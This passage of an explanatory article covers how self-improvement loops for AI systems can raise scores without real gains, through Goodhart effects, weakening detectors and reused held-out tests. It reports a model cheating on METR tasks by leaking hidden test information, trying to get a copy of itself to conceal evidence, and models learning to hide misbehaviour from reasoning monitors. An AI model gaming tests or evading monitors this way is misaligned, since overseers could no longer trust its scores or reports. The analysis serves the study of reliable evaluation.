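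In most of his runs, a few wrong labels would not have changed that choice. Reader failures made up nine of the ten failures in one run, eight of 13 in another and 11 of 14 in a third. In a fourth run, they outnumbered budget-truncation by 13 to seven, so four mislabelled reader failures would have been enough to reverse the order. The fifth run had only six failures, split three to three, so a single wrong label would have decided which category came first.

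Nakajima still has to carry out the human audit, which would particularly check the distinction between reader failures and budget-truncation. The run where ten answers became right shows why this check is needed. The loop had changed only the reader's instructions, and the detectors had labelled eight of the ten as reader failures. They had labelled the other two as budget-truncation, which better instructions should not fix. Either the reader answered those two correctly from incomplete evidence, or the labels were wrong.

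The five sets of working questions produced only 64 failures, few enough for two people to label all of them. They would need to label them independently and without seeing the detectors' labels. Comparing the two people's labels would show how clear the categories are, and comparing their labels with the detectors' would show how often the loop had worked on the wrong part of the assistant. They should also check whether each answer counted as a failure was really wrong.

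## How can the score rise while the system gets worse, with nothing tampered with?

A system can get worse while its score rises, even after people have labelled a sample of failures, corrected the detectors and locked them. They checked the detectors on what the system did before the loop began. The optimiser then searches over many rounds for versions that score higher, and some of those versions behave in ways that nobody saw during the check.

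The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording covers several mechanisms, only some of which can make the system worse.

### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

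Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form, the metric is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest candidate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then

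expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Suppose the candidates in a loop differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. True accuracy then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, of the variance in scores, so a candidate that scores 5 points above the average is really about 1 point better. The score exaggerates the gain, but the system did improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

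This holds only if the noise rarely causes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. For example, suppose a scoring bug gives full marks to one candidate in a thousand. A loop that tries 20 candidates will probably never trigger the bug, but a loop that tries 20,000 will probably select a candidate because of it.

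The extremal form appears when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a judge learned from answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. A loop that keeps raising this judge's score may arrive at 2,000-word answers that nobody wants to read. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The rule behind the metric may always have been too simple, though this did not show over the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply.

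The causal form comes from acting on something that merely accompanies quality. An assistant that quotes a passage from the user's chats may be right more often, because it can quote only when it has found the passage. If the metric gives credit for quotations, the optimiser can add the instruction "always quote a passage". The assistant will then quote something in every answer, including those for which it found nothing relevant. (Manheim and Garrabrant also put direct manipulation of the metric here, such as a teacher changing grades. In an improvement loop that is tampering.)

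The adversarial form needs a second agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a language model in a loop that is rewarded for each failure it repairs could plant faults that this round's tests do not cover, then earn rewards for repairing them when a later round's tests cover them.

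*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because, with well-behaved noise, a higher score still means a better system on average. If a system gets worse while its score rises, the cause is either one of the other mechanisms or noise with a long tail.

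### The score that keeps rising past the peak

To observe quality falling while a score rises, an experimenter needs to know the true quality at every step, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised against a fixed proxy and tracked the gold score.

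They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the model itself trains on the proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's usual answers. The gold score followed

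best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. In both cases the gold score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score keeps going up.

A numerical example with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, shows how slowly this can happen. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the gold score for any n. The score is 0.90 with 10 answers and 1.18 with 100. It peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Someone who tested only up to 1,000 answers would see only improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results when they tested it up to 60,000.

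Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better, as did proxies trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers were surprised that a larger model under optimisation did not over-optimise more than a small one. In reinforcement learning, they also tried a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

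They relate the curve to the four forms. Some of the shortfall in α looks like regressional noise. They attribute the downward bend, which well-behaved noise cannot produce, mainly to the extremal form. Replacing the proxy during optimisation should help only with the bend. If it is retrained k times at equal distances and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a final gold score that is higher by βd log k, with the α term unchanged.

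These experiments used models of the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiments also treat the gold model as a perfect stand-in for people, so they leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

The formulas are hard to transfer to a loop that edits prompts or code, because nobody has an equivalent of d for such a loop. The number of candidates tried is a poor substitute. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little distance, and a language model that reads the failures before it writes an edit targets its changes in this way.

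### A locked evaluator at Amazon

A recent industrial case has no gold score, but the people who looked at the output could easily see the fault. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran improvement loops on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks. They followed AutoResearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training script and keeps the edits that raise a score on held-out data. The model could see the evaluator's output but could not change the evaluator.

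One of their two systems gave each book a code with several levels, like directions to a shelf. Books that share the first part of the code belong to one broad cluster, and books that share the first two parts belong to a narrower one. The main metric was

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of the books within a cluster at each of the first three levels.

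The model raised this number by increasing the number of available codes. More codes give smaller clusters, and the books in a small cluster are more alike. At the deeper levels the clusters shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy unusable. Similarity within a cluster is a fair sign of a good cluster at ordinary sizes, but not when the cluster holds only one book. This is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

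Chandran and colleagues restricted the number of levels and added a metric for how usable the clusters were. They also explained in the model's instructions why each metric mattered, and people checked the results between runs. They describe these measures as a partial remedy. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, no version met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. They conclude that the targets conflict and that more tuning would not have helped. This is plausible, but the failed search does not prove it.

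Weighted coherence for this system rose from 0.348 to 0.735, which is the paper's headline result. The loop enlarged the set of codes in its first phase, among other changes, and kept the larger set in every later phase. Part of the rise may therefore reflect smaller clusters rather than better ones, and the paper does not separate the two. After the researchers added the genre requirement, the model could no longer recover coherence just by adding codes, and the best score fell from 0.692 to 0.633. They also changed how the books were represented at the same time, so the fall has two possible causes.

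In Chandran and colleagues' own case, the lock ruled out tampering, but the model still raised the score by doing what the metric rewarded. This contradicts their claim elsewhere in the paper that an agent unable to change the evaluator's code cannot inflate its score by gaming the metric.

They also say that their other system could not have this problem, because it optimised a single number, how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommendations. But that leaves no second measure that could reveal the problem. At one point the model found that about 83% of the catalogue had no representation and fixed that, although the metric did not reward the fix. The score could also stay the same if a change damaged that part of the catalogue. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet compared either system's metric with what customers do.

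### Broken answers inside a rising total

The share of correct answers in Nakajima's loop is much closer to what users want than the similarity of books in a cluster. But his most closely analysed run shows two ways that share can mislead.

The reader's new instructions contained rules tied to the benchmark's question types. The rule about recent values covered "knowledge-update" questions, and it broke the answer to the Converse question because the benchmark gives that question the same label. The other broken answer was to a user who asked which bike they had serviced the previous weekend, which the assistant had answered correctly before the change. The benchmark labels this question "temporal-reasoning", and the new rule for that type explained how to work out someone's age by subtracting years. According to Nakajima, the rule led the assistant towards a calculation that the question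 didn't need.

The instructions used a question's type as a proxy for the reasoning it needs, even where the two differ. A breakdown by type does not reveal the damage. The assistant got 15 knowledge-update questions and 18 temporal questions right both before and after the change, because in each group one newly correct answer offset the newly wrong one. Nakajima had to read the two questions the assistant newly got wrong to find the fault. He proposes replacing such rules with code that checks what a question requires, for example whether it asks for a count, but he has not built or tested this. A user who mostly asks how often something happened might find the assistant worse after the change.

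The second problem is that the judge may prefer confident answers. If it does, the problem is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. In the original assistant, hedging is a fair sign of a wrong answer, because a reader that hedges has often failed to find the answer. Telling the reader not to hedge removes the sign but may leave the answer just as wrong.

If eight of the ten answers newly marked right were still wrong but more confidently worded, the other two only made up for the two that broke, and the true gain was zero. If nine were still wrong, the assistant got worse while its score rose by eight points. There is no evidence that the judge made nearly that many mistakes, but the reported numbers don't rule it out.

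Nakajima did check one related risk. Six of the held-out questions had no answer in the user's chats, and the assistant correctly declined to answer all six before and after the change. With only six cases, finding no errors is still compatible with a new error rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Nakajima also notes that the check concerns a different fault, because the newly right answers were to questions whose evidence was present.

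### How selection changes a detector's error rates

The same detector, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.94, flags 12.9% of runs in a loop where 10% truly fail. Correcting for the known error rates recovers the 10%, but selection can change those rates.

Consider an edit that leaves every failure in place but makes half of the detectable ones look normal. A detector for invented test results might search for a typical phrase, for instance, and the edited agent might word its reports differently. Sensitivity falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The detector now flags

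0.375 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 9.15%

of runs, and the correction with the old error rates gives

(0.0915 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.0315 / 0.69 ≈ 4.6%

The corrected failure rate has dropped by more than half although nothing improved. A gate that requires fewer flagged failures would accept the edit.

| What happened | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Flagged | Corrected with old rates |
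|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the loop | 10% | 0.75 | 12.9% | 10% |
| Half the failures repaired at random | 5% | 0.75 | 9.5% | 5% |
| Half repaired, all of a kind the detector catches | 5% | 0.50 | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| Nothing repaired, half as many detected | 10% | 0.375 | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| More failures, half as many detected | 15% | 0.375 | 10.7% | 6.8% |

In the last row, the system has 50% more failures than at the start, but the report shows an improvement. At a sensitivity of 0.375, the true failure rate would have to reach about 22% before the detector flagged as many runs as it did originally.

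In the third row, no failures are disguised. The detector catches 75 of the 100 failures in 1,000 runs and misses 25. If the optimiser repairs 50 of the 75 caught, 50 failures remain, and the detector misses half of them. The system has improved, but the corrected figure overstates the improvement because the failures the detector misses are left unrepaired. A fixed detector's sensitivity is therefore likely to fall as the loop runs, even if every repair is sound.

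The remedy is to measure the detector's error rates again on the changed system, which requires people to read runs that the detector did not flag. About 3% of unflagged runs contain a missed failure at the start, and about 7% do after the disguising edit. A reviewer who reads 100 of them would find about three missed failures in the first case and seven in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone would have to read several hundred unflagged runs to establish that a detector has lost half its sensitivity.

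### Fewer alarms or better hiding?

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in practice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

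The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| no result (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

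The standard method works only for the cheating that METR detects. If a later model cheated as often but hid it better, METR would record the undetected attempts as successes, and the estimate would move from the first row towards the last without any gain in ability. This is the same problem as the invented detector's falling sensitivity, but with much larger consequences.

METR draws a similar lesson about the model's conduct. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

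Training can teach a model to evade detection without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of cheating. If the developer trains the model to produce reasoning that the monitor accepts, the model can earn the reward by cheating less, or by cheating as before and not writing about it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) discusses this danger. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning text, because that decision reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

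The same distinction applies to a detector in an improvement loop. If its alarms count against a candidate at the gate, selection favours any change that stops the alarms. If the alarms go only to a person, the loop has no direct way to select for such changes.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A better metric would have helped in most of these cases, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate can get every decision right if candidates may be arbitrary programs. The paper treats the system as a program and uses a very simple measure of quality. A program is worth 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it is worth 0 otherwise.

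A gate looks at the current program p and a candidate q, always reaches a decision, and accepts or rejects. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that it is worth 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q), that is, on itself as the candidate.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

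If the gate accepts q, then q is worth 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If it rejects q, then q is worth 1, so it has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result, guarantees that such a program exists even though it refers to its own code.

Dropping one of the two requirements makes the problem trivial, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. Randomness does not help. If a gate uses coin flips and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would give the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write but does not stop it from existing, and the optimiser learns something about the gate from each decision the loop reveals.

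Real loops impose limits that rule out this construction. If the gate allows each candidate T steps and considers a finite number of candidates, it can run them all and pick one that scores higher. The program q would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0. In this setting, the paper proves that a gate can be reliable and never miss an available improvement, but only as measured by the time-limited score.

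That qualification matters over several rounds. Take four tasks and three versions of a system:

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | right, too slow | right, too slow | right, too slow | right, too slow | 0 | 4 |
| Second | right, in time | right, too slow | right, too slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Third | right, in time | right, in time | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

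The timed score goes 0, 1, 2 while the true score goes 4, 3, 2. Each update makes one slow answer fast and makes another wrong that was already too slow to count toward the timed score. Both updates raise the timed score, so the gate correctly accepts them. The example involves no noise, faulty detector or adversary, and nobody has tampered with the instrument. The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the system always ends up solving half of the tasks it could solve at the start.

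These are worst-case results, so they do not show that self-improvement is impossible or that gates are useless in practice. Under the first theorem, every gate fails on some candidate, but a loop may never produce that candidate. The drifting versions are also artificial, since their inventors programmed them to sit idle until time ran out. An update that made all four answers fast would have scored 4 and passed the same gate. The example does show that a loop can decline even with a correct gate and a perfectly measured score, if the score leaves something out.

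### Measures outside the loop

The obvious safeguard is to keep a second measure that plays no part in selection, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold score. If the optimised score rises while the second one falls, something has gone wrong. This check is weaker if the optimiser can work towards the second measure. The model could see the metrics that Chandran and colleagues added, and could take them into account like the first one. People can also spoil a second measure by stopping each run where it is highest, because they are then selecting on it themselves. A held-out test becomes less reliable in the same way when people repeatedly use it for selection.

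The second measure also has to make different errors from the first. A second language model that also prefers confident answers would have approved the same changes in Nakajima's loop, while a person who compared each changed answer with the user's chats might have rejected them.

To catch drift beyond a time limit, *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends a short test in every round and a longer one from time to time. In the example with four tasks, a long enough test would show the scores 4, 3 and 2 at once. But the longer test also has a time limit, and the next loss can appear after it. It is an open question how fast the decline can grow when the optimiser adapts to the schedule of long tests.

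Several detectors are better than one if they make different mistakes. Three independent detectors, each with a sensitivity of 0.75, would all miss the same failure only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). They would also raise more false alarms. If each has a specificity of 0.94 and any one of them can raise the alarm, they will flag about 17% of the runs in which nothing went wrong. If the detectors share their blind spots, all three miss the same 25% of failures, and the extra two add nothing. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Selection also works against the independence measured at the start, because a failure that any one detector catches counts against a candidate, so the failures that survive are the ones all three miss.

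Of these remedies, only human review lets someone question the metric itself. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that must always halt with an answer. At Amazon, people checking between runs saw that coherence had stopped meaning what they wanted, and Chandran and colleagues doubt that such loops can run without people.

Human judgement is also a proxy, though. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The evaluators were honest and were watching the right thing, but they couldn't see the difference from their angle. Reviewers of an improvement loop are in a similar position if they see only flagged runs or the system's own summary. They need a random sample of ordinary runs, the evidence the system had, and enough time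 to notice that a confident answer is wrong.

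## Why does a held-out test become less reliable with repeated use?

A metric can measure exactly what people want and still mislead, because a loop computes it on a limited number of cases. On 100 questions, an assistant may score several points above or below its true accuracy by luck. Good luck is as likely as bad when people use those questions once, but a loop that uses them repeatedly to decide which changes to keep tends to keep changes that scored well by luck.

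### What a yes or no gives away

An optimiser can learn about held-out cases without seeing them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker submits a random list of answers and learns only whether at least half were right. The lists that pass agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. After 20 lists, the attacker takes a majority vote on each question among the lists that passed.

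By a rough calculation (not in the paper), the combined list gets about 60 of the 100 questions right, or about 70 if it combines 100 lists. On new questions, the attacker would still get half right.

An optimisation loop can overfit to the held-out cases in the same way without any deliberate attack on the test. Each accepted change stays in the system and later changes build on it, so the system collects edits that happened to suit those cases.

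*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits how unreliable a held-out set can become by counting the candidates the optimiser could produce. After k yes-or-no answers from the gate, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each leads the optimiser to a particular next candidate. The held-out set stays reliable if it gives a fair score to every candidate that could come up.

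For one candidate chosen in advance, the probability that n cases misstate its accuracy by more than τ is at most

2 exp(−2τ²n)

With 1,000 cases and a τ of 10 points, the bound for a single candidate is about four in a billion. After 20 answers there are about a million possible histories, and multiplying the bound by that number gives 0.4%. After 30 answers the product is above 1, so it no longer gives any guarantee. With only 100 cases, the bound is 27% even for a single candidate. These figures are for the worst case, and an optimiser that isn't exploiting the gate's answers will usually make the test less unreliable than they suggest.

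### The best of twenty

At 78% accuracy, a score on 100 cases has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 4.1 points. Suppose an optimiser writes 20 candidates that have no real effect, and their scores vary independently. On average, the highest of the 20 scores is 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the top-scoring candidate looks about 7.7 points better than it is.

The effect is somewhat smaller when candidates are tested on the same questions, because they share the luck of which questions were chosen and only the answers that change can move the score. If a useless candidate changes 13 answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the change in its score has a standard deviation of √13, or 3.6 points. The best of 20 such candidates still appears to gain about 6.7 points.

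Nakajima's gate does not pick the best candidate. It accepts any candidate that does no worse, so with 13 changed answers a useless one passes exactly half the time. With 12, it can also tie, and it passes 61% of the time. A stricter gate lets through fewer useless candidates but also rejects more good ones:

| Gain the gate requires on 100 cases | Useless candidates that pass | Candidates with a true gain of 5 points that pass |
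|---|---|---|
| none (no worse) | 50% | 93% |
| at least 2 points | 29% | 82% |
| at least 4 points | 13% | 63% |
| at least 6 points | 5% | 40% |

The table assumes that every candidate changes 13 answers. Raising the threshold improves one column but worsens the other, while adding cases can improve both.

### Six accepted changes, one point gained

Nakajima's two earliest runs shared one held-out set. In the run mentioned earlier, scores rose 18 points on the working questions but 4 on the held-out ones. In the other, they rose 8 and 3 points. The gaps show only that some of the new instructions didn't help beyond the working questions, not that the held-out set had become unreliable. One such instruction, from the first of these runs, was a rule about counting weddings.

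Repeated acceptance caused trouble in one of the five main runs. Nakajima identifies these by their seeds, the numbers that fix the random draw of questions. Seed 5 is the run that rose from 78% to 88%, and seed 101 is the run that rose from 78% to 79%. He reports these held-out gains for the changes to the reader's instructions, with the numbers of newly right and newly wrong answers in brackets:

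| Accepted change | Seed 5 | Seed 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 (8 right, 0 wrong) | +1 (7 right, 6 wrong) |
| 2 | +5 (6 right, 1 wrong) | +7 (9 right, 2 wrong) |
| 3 | +8 (9 right, 1 wrong) | +9 (13 right, 4 wrong) |
| 4 | +10 (11 right, 1 wrong) | 0 (5 right, 5 wrong) |
| 5 | | +1 (7 right, 6 wrong) |

The seed 101 run also accepted a change to the search scores, which raised held-out accuracy from 80% to 85%. With all six changes installed, the assistant scored 79%. Nakajima calls this over-promotion. The assistant had started at 88% on its working questions, so there was little to repair, but the loop continued until it ran out of categories to work on.

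The figures in the table are hard to interpret. Nakajima describes each one as the gain over the version without that change. If so, seed 5's gains add up to 31 points, which would take the assistant from 78% to 109%. He attributes the mismatch to noise and to later changes reworking questions that earlier ones had already addressed. But a change that reworks those questions should show a small gain, so the noise would have to be much larger than the two to four points he estimates.

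A simpler possible explanation is that every figure measures the change from the starting assistant. That would explain why the last entry for each seed exactly matches the total for the whole run, including the numbers of newly right and newly wrong answers. Seed 5 would then have gone from 78% to 86%, 83%, 86% and 88%. Seed 101 would have reached 87% before the next accepted instruction change lowered it to 78%.

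If the gate also compared candidates with the starting assistant, it had a serious fault. It would accept a fall of nine points because 78% is no worse than the starting score. A gate that compares each candidate with the version it would replace should reject that fall.

Nakajima proposes two remedies but has tested neither. One is to raise the gate's threshold from zero to about 2 points, which the code already allows. The other is to stop the run when new changes no longer produce gains larger than the noise. He predicts that this rule would have stopped seed 101 after its third instruction change and let seed 5 keep all four. He devised the rule after seeing those two runs, so they can't be used to test it. If the figures measure changes from the start, seed 5's second change was a drop from 86% to 83%, and the rule might have stopped that run early.

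Over-promotion is a different problem from an inflated score. In the seed 101 run, the reported gain of one point was not inflated, but users got an assistant with six changes and almost no benefit. Selection also had little chance to inflate scores, because the gate rejected only two candidates across the five runs. In the run that rose from 74% to 82%, the gate tested only one candidate, so reuse within the run cannot explain the gain.

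### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the optimiser and the held-out cases. The optimiser may use its working cases freely. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the working cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the working score.
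3. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If the scores agree, the optimiser gets little information beyond that fact, and if they disagree, the noise hides the contribution of any single case. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member.

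The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An optimiser can therefore test very many candidates, as long as few of them overfit.

For a small loop, the guarantee is expensive. With 20 candidates, a τ of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem asks for about 1.1 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter privacy parameters are possible, so this overstates the need. But simply counting histories does far better here. If the gate releases nothing except 20 yes-or-no answers, the same accuracy requires

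ln(2 × 2²⁰ / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 880 cases

An error of 10 points is still too large for a loop meant to detect gains of 5, and halving the error takes four times as many cases.

Thresholdout also needs the working and held-out scores to be close when there is no overfitting. Before seed 5 made any changes, its assistant scored 58% on the working questions and 78% on the held-out ones. For seed 101, the scores were 88% and 78%. With sets of 50 and 100 questions, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 7 points. The algorithm could treat such a gap as overfitting and use up its budget before the optimiser had done anything. Dwork and colleagues describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the working score is higher, which would help with seed 5 but not with seed 101.

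### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm was made for competition leaderboards, where participants see a score after every submission. The Ladder keeps a record of the best score so far and handles each new submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the held-out cases.
2. If this is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin, it publishes the new error rate, rounded, and records it as the best.
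3. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

A participant whose submission doesn't beat the best score by the required margin learns nothing about how close it came. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the best error rate can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions arrive, so there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback than if every score were public.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's published best score stays close to the true one, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random lists can produce an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score, so participants get no estimate for the other submissions, and the Ladder does not report real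 improvements smaller than its margin. With the Ladder, guaranteeing an error below 10 points for 20 submissions takes tens of thousands of cases.

A more practical version calculates its margin as the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. If 13 of 100 answers change, the margin is about 3.6 points, and a candidate that is no real improvement passes 13% of the time. Blum and Hardt regard this test as a heuristic because its statistics assume that submissions don't depend on earlier results.

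This rule could replace the "no worse" condition in Nakajima's gate. If his figures are gains over the previous version, and the author model had proposed the same changes, the rule would have accepted all four changes in seed 5 and only the second and third instruction changes in seed 101. If the figures are gains over the starting assistant, the rule would probably have kept one instruction change in each run, and the runs would have ended near 86% and 85%. In either case, it would have avoided most of the useless changes in seed 101.

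### Cheaper protections

A third set of cases that the loop never uses gives an unbiased score for the final version. Nakajima proposes such a set, and his benchmark already has enough questions for one. Each run used 150 of the 500 questions and left 350 unused. Testing the starting and final assistants on those 350 would reduce the standard error of each score from 4.1 points to about 2.2.

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, similarly ranks teams on one part of the test data during the contest and on another part at the end. Shah and Kathrotia recommend freezing the harness before the final test and taking the development tasks from a separate collection, filtered to remove overlap with the test. The third set is fully trustworthy only once, because if people look at the result, adjust the loop and test again, they are using it as another gate.

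Using fresh cases for every decision avoids reuse, but they run out quickly. Nakajima's benchmark has enough questions for four sets of 100 after 50 are set aside as working questions, but seven candidates reached the held-out gate in the run with seed 101. The loop would also have to run both the current version and the candidate on each new set, because sets differ in difficulty.

A cap on queries needs no extra resources. People decide before the run how many candidates may be tested on the held-out cases, and a test on the working cases, which uses fewer resources, filters out the rest, as Nakajima's loop already does. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit. It also rounds the scores it releases, but only to five decimal places, far too fine to stop the attack with random lists.

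A cap has to cover everyone who uses the same cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Running several loops against one held-out set, or restarting one loop until it does well, has the same effect as opening more accounts.

### Why have contests shown so little overfitting?

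The theory concerns the worst case, and real competitions have often shown much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The public ranking used 3,600 cases and the final ranking used 8,400. Overfitting would have raised the public scores above the final ones, but the top 50 submissions scored slightly lower on the public cases, a difference no larger than random splitting of the data would explain. Two larger studies from 2019, by Recht and colleagues on image classification and by Roelofs and colleagues on Kaggle contests, also found little overfitting from test reuse.

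One reason Blum and Hardt suggest is that teams in effect run the Ladder themselves if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission is well above their previous best. The best submissions in the photograph contest also tended to fail on the same cases, which leaves less random variation to select on. A large test helps too. With 3,600 cases and 78% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the best of 20 useless candidates looks only 1.3 points better than it is.

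Most of these conditions are weaker in current improvement loops. Their held-out sets often contain 100 cases or fewer, and a gate that accepts ties does not require a clear improvement. A program can also submit candidates continuously. Successive versions of an assistant resemble each other, which limits the damage from reusing the test, but variation in the hosted model's answers adds further noise.

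Results for agents are less encouraging than those for contests, but they mostly concern overfitting to the tasks that the optimiser works on. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that rewrites an agent's harness over five rounds, using three language models and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When they searched and tested on the same tasks, with pass-or-fail feedback, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then used 45 tasks for the search, ten to choose the best version and 34 for a final test. On those 34 tasks, the average was 63.2% both before and after.

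Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the loop is prone to severe overfitting, but their numbers support a more modest conclusion, that it improved the harness very little. The gain on the search tasks was only about two points, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. Choosing a version by its results on ten tasks is also close to choosing at random, since a single task changes the score by 10 points. And with 34 test tasks, a true gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

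In a more informative comparison, they let each model attempt every task five times with the original harness and used the task's own tests to pick a successful attempt. The average rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. When the model had to pick its best attempt without the tests, the average was only 72.3%. Most of the 14.4-point gain therefore came from using the tests to choose the answer, and a user without such tests would not get that part of the gain.

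Other evidence is mixed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an unrestricted loop got the highest score on its development tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks, while more than doubling the tokens used per task. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) reports "best-test" scores of 98% and 100% on unseen tasks from two suites of simple puzzle games. If "best-test" means the best score among several versions tested on the same unseen tasks, the selection arithmetic applies to these scores too.

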